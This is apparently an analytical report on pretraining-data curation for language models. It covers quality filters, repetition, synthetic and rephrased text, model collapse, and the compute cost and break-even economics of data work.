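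This result depended on raising weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training and makes memorization harder. A model with 12.6 billion parameters, trained for ten epochs on 252 billion total tokens, scored 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with twice as much. A single epoch of fresh filtered text gave 55.0, so doubling weight decay recovered more than half of the points lost to repetition. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly with the square root of the number of epochs.

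The largest training runs today resemble that experiment. Mohri and colleagues put those runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, citing a 2025 document on xAI's Grok 4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute would train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. That is about 11 epochs of DCLM-Baseline, with 2 unique tokens per parameter, almost the same as in the 12.6-billion-parameter experiment. If the experiment's result holds at that scale, strict filtering still helps, but not by a wide margin. Fang and colleagues expect that with much more compute than this relative to the amount of text, heavily repeated DCLM-Baseline would give worse results than RefinedWeb repeated a couple of times.

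Larger models also do better with milder filters when no text repeats at all. The researchers behind *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* used BETR, their benchmark-targeted filter, to train models on the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of Nemotron-CC. The best share was 3 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP, 10 percent at around 10²² and 30 percent at 10²³. They fitted the rule

share kept (in percent) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

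so the best share doubles with every 16-fold increase in compute. Taken literally, the rule reaches 100 percent at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the largest budgets. But "no filter" here means all of Nemotron-CC, which its makers had already cleaned, deduplicated and partly rephrased. The models behind the fit used at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the BETR team warns that the rule may not hold as the share approaches 100 percent.

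The team suggests that larger models can learn from noisier text and benefit from its variety. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives more weight to the scarcity of high-quality text. In its experiments, the best quality cutoff loosened from the 95th to the 90th percentile once training passed 5 billion tokens. When text of every quality level was repeated equally often, better text always gave a lower loss. Both explanations could be right, and both support loosening the filter as the compute budget grows.

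### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues extended this advice to the case where compute does not matter, and asked which dataset then gives the lowest loss. They could not train on the full 240-trillion-token DCLM pool, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They then filtered each sample, so that the filtered and unfiltered versions kept the same relative sizes as in the full pool. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters for longer and longer, tuning weight decay as Fang and colleagues had advised. The main measure was the average loss on held-out text from C4 (a cleaned web dataset), FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (a synthetic dataset).

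They tried five filters on the 670-million-token sample: three single steps of the DCLM pipeline, the complete RefinedWeb rules, and the full DCLM pipeline with its classifier. The mildest filter left about 338 million tokens, and the full pipeline left only 14 million.

The unfiltered sample was the worst of the six datasets at low compute and the best at high compute. Given enough training, every model size from 330 million parameters up did better on it than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters, and a larger model would probably have done better still. Even after 100 billion tokens, the 15-million-parameter model never came close to doing as well on the unfiltered sample as on the four more mildly filtered versions.

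The DCLM filter would have left 14 million tokens, which may be too little text for any model and so an unfair test of the filter. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, about seven times as much. The unfiltered sample still performed better.

They also added junk to the sample. Some of it was random strings, with "words" of three to eight random letters, and the rest was additional web pages with their words in random order. Shuffled pages raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter model at every amount tested. But after about 11 billion tokens of training, 330-million-parameter models that had the shuffled pages reached a lower loss than those trained on the sample alone, except at the highest amount, eight times as much junk as real text. Random strings mostly didn't help, but they did less harm to larger models.

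Shuffled pages can help because they still contain information. A page about France has "France" and "Paris" near each other even in random order. The benefit disappeared for the first word of a document, where the model has no earlier text to indicate whether the page is shuffled. So junk seems to do large models little harm when they can distinguish it from normal text. A fluent page that names the wrong capital of France would be harder to distinguish and might do more harm, but Mohri and colleagues found few such contradictions when they checked the crawl against exam questions.

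They also give a mathematical argument for why size matters, using a much simpler model than a transformer. It predicts an output by multiplying the input by a matrix of rank r, where the rank is the number of independent patterns that the matrix can hold. The training data mixes several tasks, each with one pattern to learn. Some tasks may be junk, but their inputs never overlap, so the model can tell them apart. The lowest achievable error is then

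σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

where the σ² values, sorted from largest to smallest, are the errors that result from leaving out each pattern. Suppose that two useful patterns have values of 5 and 1 and a junk pattern has a value of 3. A model of rank 2 minimizes its error by learning the 5 and the 3, so the junk displaces a useful pattern. A model of rank 3 learns all of them, and the junk costs it nothing.

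The argument explains why low-quality text stops doing harm once a model is large enough, but not why it would help. It also assumes unlimited data and perfectly separable inputs, and neither assumption holds for web text.

### The predicted crossing point

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch on the 670-million-token sample, three epochs on a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten epochs on a sample of 10 billion. A sample 15 times larger thus needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer epochs. For a model with 80 million parameters, the unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest sample.

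Mohri and colleagues extrapolated the crossing point to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio they take from DeepSeek V4, and the other assumes four epochs. Both give about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest runs they cite. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, a tenth of what their estimate requires.

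The two estimates match on compute but imply very different models. Under the rule C ≈ 6ND, training on 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the entire crawl, while training for four epochs implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

The prediction is a very long extrapolation. Training a 1-billion-parameter model for ten epochs on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the prediction extends to more than a billion times the compute of that crossing. The compute needed grows roughly with the square of the pool's size, because a larger pool needs a larger model and more training tokens. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample, so if the true exponent were 2.2 instead of 2, the crossing would require about 7 times as much compute. The fitted lines match their points almost perfectly, but they are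 based on at most four model sizes.

The prediction also applies only to RefinedWeb, which is filtered with rules. It does not cover when the full crawl would overtake data filtered by a classifier like DCLM's, let alone by a filter whose strictness is adjusted to the compute budget.

Duplicates add another uncertainty, because small samples contain few of them. When Fang and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline from 20 times as much of the crawl, the share of near-duplicates rose from 33 to 83 percent. They found a similar but weaker trend in RefinedWeb. The full crawl, filtered or not, therefore contains much less new text than its token count suggests. Experiments on small samples cannot show whether duplicates reduce the value of the filtered or the unfiltered version more. Mohri and colleagues do not expect duplicates to change their general conclusion.

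Loss understates the benefit of quality filters, which mainly raise scores on exam questions. But the held-out text came from three curated datasets, and one of them, FineWeb-Edu, consists of the kind of page that educational filters favor. Training on the unfiltered sample still gave the lowest loss on all three. Results on three easy benchmarks, including the easier half of ARC, were roughly similar but noisier. None of this shows what would happen on MMLU, where filtering has helped most and where models this small are unlikely to do better than guessing.

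All the models were dense, which means they use every parameter for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit to repeated text faster than dense models, whether the text comes from web pages, academic papers, code or Wikipedia. A small filtered dataset would therefore stop helping them after fewer repetitions, which could bring the crossing point closer.

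### Between a strict filter and none

The same study also compared one pass over unfiltered DCLM text with 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline. The unfiltered text did better, which supports Mohri and colleagues. But *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* concludes that a milder filter with fewer repetitions would probably beat both. That conclusion matters more in practice than the distant crossing point, because developers can keep any share of the crawl, not just 2 percent or all of it.

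A developer can repeat documents according to their quality instead of setting one cutoff for everything. Fang and colleagues tested this with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens, drawn from a sample full of duplicates. Training on the unaltered sample gave a score of 34.1. The score was 40.4 when they removed the duplicates and repeated the remaining documents about three times each, and also when they kept only the best documents and repeated each five times. Repeating the best documents up to five times and weaker ones less often raised the score slightly further, to 41.2.

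Another option is to keep the weaker text and label it. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes models trained with a quality label in front of each document, so they can learn from poor text without treating it as equal to good text. Training on only the best tier began to hurt performance beyond about 10²¹ FLOP. Including the lower tiers helped at every compute budget tested, and helped more as compute grew. All the versions used labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of discarding text.

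Developers can also predict the best data mix before a large run. *InfoLaw* (2026) gives a formula for estimating the loss from model size, training tokens, the mix of quality levels and the amount of repetition. On new mixes and larger runs, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, the formula's average error was 0.15 percent. It also accounts for cases where giving more weight to the best text makes the model worse because that text repeats too often.

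Even a developer with enough compute to reach the crossing point might not want a model that large. Companies often prefer a smaller model trained for longer because it is cheaper to run, and unfiltered text harms small models most. The BETR team found that when model size stays fixed and only the training gets longer, the best filter loosens much more slowly. Fang and colleagues found that with more training tokens per parameter, DCLM-Baseline could be repeated more times before it lost its advantage over RefinedWeb. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, for example, would go through DCLM-Baseline only about four times.

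## Can synthetic and textbook-style text stand in for more compute?

Besides filtering existing pages, developers can have a language model write new training text or rewrite old pages. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, replacing a third or more of the web text with rewritten text cut the training needed to reach a given result several-fold. Most of those figures use lightly cleaned web text as the baseline, and they leave out the compute used to generate the rewritten text.

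### Microsoft's phi models

Microsoft researchers drew attention to the idea in June 2023 with phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes short Python functions. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary code is poor teaching material because many files make no sense without other files, many contain little but settings, and the instructive parts are often badly explained. They wanted training text that was clear, self-contained and balanced, like a good textbook.

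Most of phi-1's training text was real code. A filter like FineWeb-Edu's, trained on grades from GPT-4, selected about 6 billion tokens out of 35 billion. GPT-3.5 wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. A model prompted only to write a textbook tends to repeat the same few lessons, so the prompts varied the topic and intended audience for the textbooks and the function name for the exercises. Microsoft kept some other details secret for commercial reasons.

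Phi-1 was trained on about eight passes through the code and textbooks, a little over 50 billion tokens, and then briefly fine-tuned on the exercises. It solved 50.6 percent of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, on the first attempt. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 33.6 percent, or about 41 percent with a more helpful prompt. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, StarCoder's training took about 230 times as much compute.

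The textbooks account for only a small part of that result. A smaller version with 350 million parameters scored 12.2 percent on HumanEval when trained on unfiltered code, 17.7 percent on filtered code, and 20.1 percent on filtered code with textbooks. Fine-tuning on the exercises then raised the score to 45 percent. Each exercise asks for a function that fits a written description, as HumanEval does.

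This raised the suspicion that the test had leaked into the training text. Gunasekar and colleagues found no copied problems, but when they compared the structure and meaning of the code, 71 of the 164 problems had a close match among the exercises. They removed the matching exercises and trained the model again:

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1, retrained | StarCoder, with prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
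| 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that leakage does not explain the result, because the retrained model still beat StarCoder overall, even after they removed 40 percent of the exercises. But the original phi-1's whole lead came from problems that resembled its exercises. On 50 new, deliberately unusual problems, which GPT-4 graded, phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder 51. Matching a model twelve times its size still saves a lot of compute, but this saving is for short Python functions, and phi-1 did much worse when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes.

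The next model, phi-1.5, extended the method to common sense and general knowledge. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text about them. They also trained a comparison model of the same size on only filtered web text and code. Phi-1.5 scored 73.4 percent on WinoGrande, against 60.4 for the comparison model, and 37.6 percent on MMLU, against 30.9. The two were level on HellaSwag. Phi-1.5 beat Meta's Llama 7B on all five common-sense tests with less than a fiftieth of the GPU time, but Llama did better on HellaSwag, a separate test.

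Phi-4, the series' December 2024 model, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Its training data included about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text from 50 datasets. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) checked whether test questions leaking into the training data could explain its scores. They tested it on American high-school mathematics contests held in November 2024, after they had finished collecting training data. Phi-4 scored higher than several much larger models, which is convincing evidence that leakage doesn't explain its performance in competition mathematics.

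Phi-4 did not fix the weak recall of facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3.0 percent, compared with 7.6 for phi-3 and 39.4 for GPT-4o, the model that served as its teacher. (These scores come from the finished model, and later training stages can change how often a model attempts an answer.)

Abdin and colleagues also found limits to what synthetic text can replace. Questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones, and small errors in a source document could badly damage the text generated from it. They therefore put a lot of work into cleaning real text, some of which they used only as source material for generating synthetic text.

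### Writing from scratch and rephrasing

*BeyondWeb* (2025), a report from the curation company DatologyAI, divides synthetic pretraining text by where its information comes from. When a model writes a textbook from scratch, the facts come from its own memory, so the method needs a knowledgeable and expensive model, and that model's mistakes and gaps end up in the text. When a model rephrases a web page, the facts are already on the page, so a much smaller model may be enough.

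Abdin and colleagues give two reasons why rephrasing text could help even though it adds no new information. The first is the order of the text. A written solution to a mathematics problem may open with the answer, which the author worked out last, and a model that predicts text from left to right cannot learn much from predicting the answer before the steps. A rewritten solution can put the steps first. The second is style. If a fact appears only in forum posts, a model may associate it with forum posts and be less likely to produce it in a conversation with a user.

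Hugging Face built FinePhrase, an open dataset, by using a language model to rephrase web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, receives a page from FineWeb with an instruction to rewrite it as a mathematical word problem with a worked solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table followed by a question about it, or a step-by-step tutorial. For example, it might turn a bakery's price list into a problem about the cost of an order. FinePhrase contains 1.35 billion of these rewritten documents, totaling 486 billion tokens. The developer then trains a model on a mixture of the new documents and ordinary web pages.

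### Controlled comparisons

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared both methods under the same conditions. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The real text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter generator rephrased some of it as clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from the crawl. Kang and colleagues then measured the models' loss on held-out text from 15 other collections.

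| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
| --- | --- |
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, at larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly higher loss |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Lower loss, but only after about 20 billion tokens |

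The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30 percent. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5 percent in small runs and rose with scale.

The 5- to 10-fold saving probably overstates what a developer would gain today, because the baseline is an unfiltered crawl. A small model's loss also barely falls late in a long run, so a slight improvement in loss corresponds to a very large saving in tokens. And Kang and colleagues found signs that adding synthetic textbooks helps larger models less when the amount of training text is fixed.

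Kang and colleagues' poor result for textbooks doesn't necessarily contradict the phi reports, because the two measured different things. Phi-1.5 did well on exam-style questions and code, while Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts many kinds of human writing, most of which look nothing like a textbook. They also used a weaker generator than GPT-3.5, and the Microsoft team put much more effort into choosing topics.

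Niklaus and colleagues scored models on benchmarks instead. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased pages and half the original text of FineWeb's most educational pages. The scores are averages over twelve tests, on the study's own scale:

| Training text | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Rewritten as math word problems | 15.3 |
| Rewritten as tables | 14.8 |
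| Rewritten as varied question-answer pairs | 14.6 |
| Rewritten as frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Rewritten as summaries | 13.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline, not rewritten | 13.8 |
| Best FineWeb pages, not rewritten | 11.8 |

Rewriting pages as problems, tables and questions did better than any filtered dataset in the comparison, but rewriting them as cleaner prose did worse than using a better filtered dataset.

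Part of that advantage may come from teaching the model the format of the tests. With SmolLM2 as the generator, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, which asks questions about a short passage, by 18.7 points over DCLM-Baseline. A gain of that size on one test raises a twelve-test average by about 1.6 points, and the finished table dataset beat DCLM-Baseline's average by 3.4 points. On HellaSwag, which rewards familiarity with ordinary writing, the table format did worse than DCLM-Baseline. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking a closer match to the benchmarks' format for better data.

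They also varied the size of the generator, using Google's Gemma 3 models and the word-problem format. The score was 13.8 with a 270-million-parameter generator, 15.3 with 1 billion parameters, and 14.8 with 27 billion. The pattern was similar when the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters. A more complicated instruction, to plan before rewriting, did need a 4-billion-parameter generator. Kang and colleagues likewise found that an 8-billion-parameter generator beat one with 3 billion, while one with 70 billion was no better and sometimes worse.

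The choice of model family mattered more than model size. SmolLM2 produced the best training text of six families, even though only 68 percent of a sample of its word problems had complete solutions. Qwen 3 always included complete solutions, but 7,619 of 10,000 of its documents began with the same word. SmolLM2 probably did better because its text was more varied, although rigid formatting was only weakly linked to lower scores across all the generators.

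Poor source pages were usable once rewritten. Training only on FineWeb's best pages gave a score of 11.8. Replacing half of them with rewritten versions of its worst pages raised the score to 13.0, so rephrasing can recover some of what a strict filter throws away. This seems to conflict with phi-4's need for nearly perfect sources, but Abdin and colleagues wanted correct multi-step reasoning, where one wrong line can spoil a whole document, and the tests used for FinePhrase are much easier.

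DatologyAI again makes the boldest claims. In *BeyondWeb*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a mix with 40 percent synthetic text needed 23 billion tokens to match the performance the same model reached after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web dataset. That is a 7.7-fold reduction in training tokens. The reduction was 2.7-fold compared with the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, mixed with web text in the same proportion.

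The second figure is more informative because RedPajama is easy to beat, but it does not isolate the effect of rewriting, since DatologyAI rephrased pages it had first selected with its own filters. *BeyondWeb* also compares its text with Cosmopedia, which has only about 27 billion tokens, so the Cosmopedia model repeated that text about 15 times in the longest runs. None of the savings account for the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

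### When real text runs out

A developer who has run out of good text can repeat it, or rewrite it and train on both versions. Two studies from 2026 tested whether rewriting the text improves a model more than repeating it.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) gave a 300-million-parameter model only 200 million tokens of real web text and put no limit on training. After they tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay to make the baseline as strong as they could, it reached a loss of 3.55 on held-out web text. They then used an 8-billion-parameter generator to rephrase every page 32 times. Training on a mixture of the real and rephrased text lowered the loss to 3.41. They estimate that the baseline would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to do as well.

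Joining related texts into very long documents, called megadocs, got more from the same pages. One version places all 32 rephrasings of a page one after another and ends with the original, which raised the figure from 1.48 to 1.64. Another cuts the page into pieces and inserts the generator's explanation of how each part leads to the next, which raised it to 1.80. Megadocs seem to work because the model can train for about five times as many steps before it overfits.

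These savings are in data, and they require extra compute. The 32 rephrasings total about 3.7 billion tokens. By the usual FLOP counts, generating them took more than twice as much compute as training the small model on the resulting mixture.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) goes further with SynPro, a system that also trains the generator during the run. Yu and Xiong started with a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla ratio recommends. A 1-billion-parameter generator rephrases each document and also turns it into questions, comparisons or explanations. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, rewards the generator for text that is clear, is faithful to the source, and should still improve the model being pretrained. Whenever that model stops improving, SynPro updates the generator and rewrites all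 the documents again.

This training raised the share of the generator's restructured documents that were faithful to their source from 35 percent to 96 percent. When Yu and Xiong removed the reward for faithfulness, SynPro lost most of its advantage.

Effective tokens measure how much fresh text would give the same average score in one pass. SynPro got 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition did from the same text at 400 million parameters, 3.7 times as many at 1.1 billion and 3.4 times as many at 2 billion. In the two larger models, it did slightly better than the same amount of training on fresh text.

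For the same number of training tokens, Yu and Xiong put SynPro's cost at 5.0 times that of repetition for the 400-million-parameter model and 2.6 times for the 1.1-billion one. That comparison charges the writing to a single pass over the text, although a run uses it for many passes. Their reported hours per token also allow a comparison of whole runs, each continued until it stopped improving:

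| H100 GPU-hours | 400 million parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating real text | 37 | 343 |
| SynPro, including the generator's training and writing | 221 | 614 |
| One pass over an equivalent amount of fresh text | 115 | 501 |

SynPro takes more compute than training on fresh text to the same effect, so it makes sense only where fresh text of that quality is unavailable. Its compute multiplier over repetition is then undefined, because more passes over the existing text would not have matched its results. The extra compute becomes a smaller share of the total as the trained model grows, since the generator stays the same size.

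### Synthetic data as a warm-up

The clearest negative result concerns pre-pretraining, which uses a very different kind of synthetic data. A model first trains on artificial patterns that a simple program can produce in unlimited amounts, and only then on natural language. The patterns are meant to teach general skills, such as tracking which elements belong together. Earlier studies had reported gains from this method.

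*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of warm-up material: sequences of nested brackets, grids of symbols that evolve under a random rule, puzzles about looking up a named value, and computer code from GitHub. The experiments moved between 1 and 10 percent of a fixed compute budget from natural language to the warm-up, with scarce text, with plentiful text, and with an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. The warm-up never produced a significantly lower loss on natural language. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text, repeating that text worked better than the warm-up.

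They also found that one of the earlier gains depended on the random starting values of the model's word vectors. With the original settings, a warm-up on the evolving grids improved perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, by 5.4 percent. Changing only those starting values improved the baseline by 9.0 percent and removed the warm-up's advantage. Models also began to forget the artificial patterns as soon as the natural text started. The warm-up helped when it was added to the normal budget and the model had 100 million tokens of natural text or fewer, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens.

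None of this material is prose written by a model, and the code is not synthetic at all, so the experiments are not evidence against rephrased or textbook-style text. Stern and colleagues do not claim that they are. But the finding about starting values applies more widely, because a poorly tuned baseline can make any new kind of data look good.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality when models train on text from earlier models. Rare material drops out a little at a time, while common material survives. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a rare craft, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them mention the craft is 37 percent. If none do, a second model trained only on those documents would learn nothing about it, and neither would any model trained only on the second one's output.

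Shumailov and co-authors formalized the idea in 2023. Later theoretical work, described by Kang and colleagues, concluded that as little as 1 percent synthetic text could do harm, though its language experiments used a very small model and simple stories.

The usual reply is that collapse requires synthetic text to replace real text. If every new model also trains on the original documents, rare material stays in the training data. Experiments with rephrased text mostly support this. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rephrased text, and their fitted curves give mixtures a lower final loss than web text alone. Training only on synthetic text in FinePhrase's tutorial format gave a score of 12.3, and mixing in real pages raised it to 14.3. The results for textbook-style text are less reassuring, since mixtures with a large share of it did show the kind of losses that the theory predicts.

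All of these experiments cover a single round of generating text and training on it, with a generator that had learned mostly from human writing. They cannot show what happens after five or ten rounds. Even SynPro's faithful rephrasings were somewhat more predictable than the originals, and that small loss of variety could accumulate over repeated rounds.

### The compute behind the generator

Published savings usually count only the compute used to train the new model. They leave out the compute used to train the generator and to write the text with it.

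Niklaus and colleagues collected figures on generating synthetic text. Their examples include REWIRE, a method that uses a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite mediocre web pages, and SYNTH, a synthetic dataset.

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens written | H100 GPU-hours | Hours per billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | 880 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | over 400 |
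| SYNTH | a fine-tuned model | 80 billion | 4,000 | 50 |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 | 30 |

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 27 H100-hours. Writing a billion tokens takes about as long, even for the text in the table that needs the fewest H100-hours per token. Writing that text takes only about a twelfth as many FLOP as training on it, but a model writes one token after another, which uses a chip far less efficiently than training does. For a 70-billion-parameter model, writing FinePhrase would take about a ninth of the H100-hours of one training pass, and writing REWIRE more than three times as many as a pass. Training several models on the same text reduces the writing time per model.

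The compute used to train the generator is much harder to account for. Phi-1's training took roughly 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters, and the same compute would train a model of that size on only about 380 million tokens. Phi-1 needed so little compute because someone else had already trained GPT-3.5. A company that downloads an open generator can reasonably leave the generator's training out of its own compute total, but a developer that has to build its own generator needs to count it, although it will also use the model for other things.

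A model trained on rephrased text could benefit from the rewriting itself or from knowledge that leaks in from the generator. Most of the evidence points to the rewriting. If knowledge were leaking in, larger generators should produce better text, but beyond a modest size they do not. Kim and colleagues found that a student model five times larger, and so closer to the generator's ability, gained more from the synthetic text. Yu and Xiong built a generator out of their own 400-million-parameter model and still got 4.8 times the effective tokens of repetition, compared with 5.2 times for an outside generator. Outside models still judged the text's quality and faithfulness, so the test was not completely isolated from them.

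Textbooks written from scratch depend much more on the generator, since it supplies the facts. Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, which Abdin and colleagues take as evidence that their methods do more than copy the teacher. They did add information that the teacher's raw output lacked, by running code to check it and by taking the majority answer among several attempts. Such checks work for code and mathematics but help much less with history or medicine, where a developer that already has the strongest model has no better-informed generator to learn from.

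## What does curation cost, and when does it pay for itself?

Filtering a web-scale dataset takes thousands or tens of thousands of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), which is little compute compared with any large training run. Rewriting a dataset that size can take a million GPU-hours or more, and that compute is easiest to recover when the model being trained is much larger than the model that does the rewriting.

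### Converting FLOP into dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, turn training compute into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the most arithmetic a chip could do in a second. For the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, it is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Utilization is the share of that peak that a training run achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

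On those assumptions, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens (4.2 × 10²² FLOP) takes 34,000 to 79,000 GPU-hours and costs $51,000 to $236,000. The earlier estimate of 27,000 hours for the same run implies 44 percent utilization, so a well-tuned run can need fewer GPU-hours than this range. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest known, would cost $0.6 to $2.8 billion, though companies with newer chips probably pay less per FLOP. The conversions below assume 25 percent utilization, at which one GPU-hour delivers about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

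### What known projects used

Few developers publish what their data work cost. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a February 2026 essay on Hugging Face's community blog, gathers several of the available figures, two of which need correcting. The table gives the corrected numbers, with dollar costs at Denain and Wu's prices.

| Work | H100 GPU-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
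| Scoring 15 trillion tokens to make FineWeb-Edu | 6,000 | $9,000 to $18,000 |
| Training test models for FineWeb | about 80,000 | $120,000 to $240,000 |
| SYNTH, all generation and training | 16,044 | $24,000 to $48,000 |
| Writing synthetic text for Arcee's models | over 1 million | at least $1.5 million to $3 million |

Penedo and colleagues estimate in their paper that they used 80,000 GPU hours to train more than 70 test models, most of which helped them choose the cleaning steps for the larger FineWeb dataset. The essay gives this figure as the total for the whole FineWeb-Edu project, but scoring the pages took another 6,000 hours. Testing therefore took about 13 times as much GPU time as running the finished filter. Neither number includes the CPU time spent extracting text from 96 snapshots of the web, or the wages of the eight people who wrote the paper, which could easily exceed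 the GPU bill.

The company Pleias generated SYNTH from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. According to the essay, 95 percent of the project's compute went to data and 5 percent to training. But *It's All Training*, a paper Pleias published in September 2026, reports that generating text took 10,804 hours (67 percent of the total) and training models took 4,936 (31 percent).

The figure for Arcee, an American company that releases open models, is the least certain. According to the essay, generating the text took over a million GPU-hours, over about a month on clusters that peaked at 2,048 H100s. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) confirms the amount of text, but its data section gives no GPU-hours. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web pages, and Arcee trained its largest model on a 17-trillion-token mix. A million GPU-hours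 would be about 125 per billion tokens generated, which is plausible, since FinePhrase took 30 and REWIRE, with its much larger generator, took 880.

### The break-even share

Suppose a training run would need C GPU-hours on the baseline data. With a compute multiplier of m, it needs only C/m on the curated data, so curation saves C − C/m. If curation itself costs K GPU-hours, it pays for itself when

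K < C − C/m

When the two sides are equal, curation and training together cost exactly C, and curation's share of that total is

break-even share = 1 − 1/m

The share is 17 percent for a multiplier of 1.2, 50 percent for 2, 83 percent for 6 and 89 percent for 9.

Rearranging the inequality shows that a project is worthwhile only if C is larger than K × m/(m − 1). Suppose a project uses 80,000 GPU-hours, as FineWeb's test models did, and m is 2. The project saves half of the uncurated run, so it saves compute overall only if that run would have used more than 160,000 GPU-hours. That is about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3.4 trillion tokens. If m were only 1.2, the uncurated run would have to exceed 480,000 GPU-hours.

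A university group training one small model should therefore download someone else's filtered dataset. For a company training a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cost of a project this size hardly matters. That run takes about 560 million GPU-hours, so the project would pay for itself if it saved one hour in 7,000.

### Why the break-even share is a ceiling

The essay recommends that open projects spend 80 percent of their compute on data. It argues that published multipliers cluster between 6 and 9, which puts the break-even share at 83 to 89 percent and makes 80 percent a conservative choice just below that range. It also recommends measuring the multiplier m in small experiments first and keeping a safety margin.

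A developer who spends the break-even share of the total on data work gets the same model for the same money as one who did no curation, and a developer slightly below that share saves only a little. If curation makes training six times as efficient (m = 6) and data work takes 80 percent of the total, the total is 83 percent of the cost of the uncurated run, a saving of 17 percent.

Following the recommendation also loses money quickly if m is lower than expected. If 80 percent of the budget goes to data, the project costs 25 percent more than the uncurated run at a multiplier of 4, and two and a half times as much at a multiplier of 2. The controlled filtering experiments described earlier found multipliers of about 2 to 5. The higher values in the essay come from easier comparisons, such as one on a single test for FineWeb-Edu, one against a lightly curated baseline for *BeyondWeb*, and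 one against a rival developer's model for Olmo 3. Multipliers measured in small runs may also shrink in larger ones.

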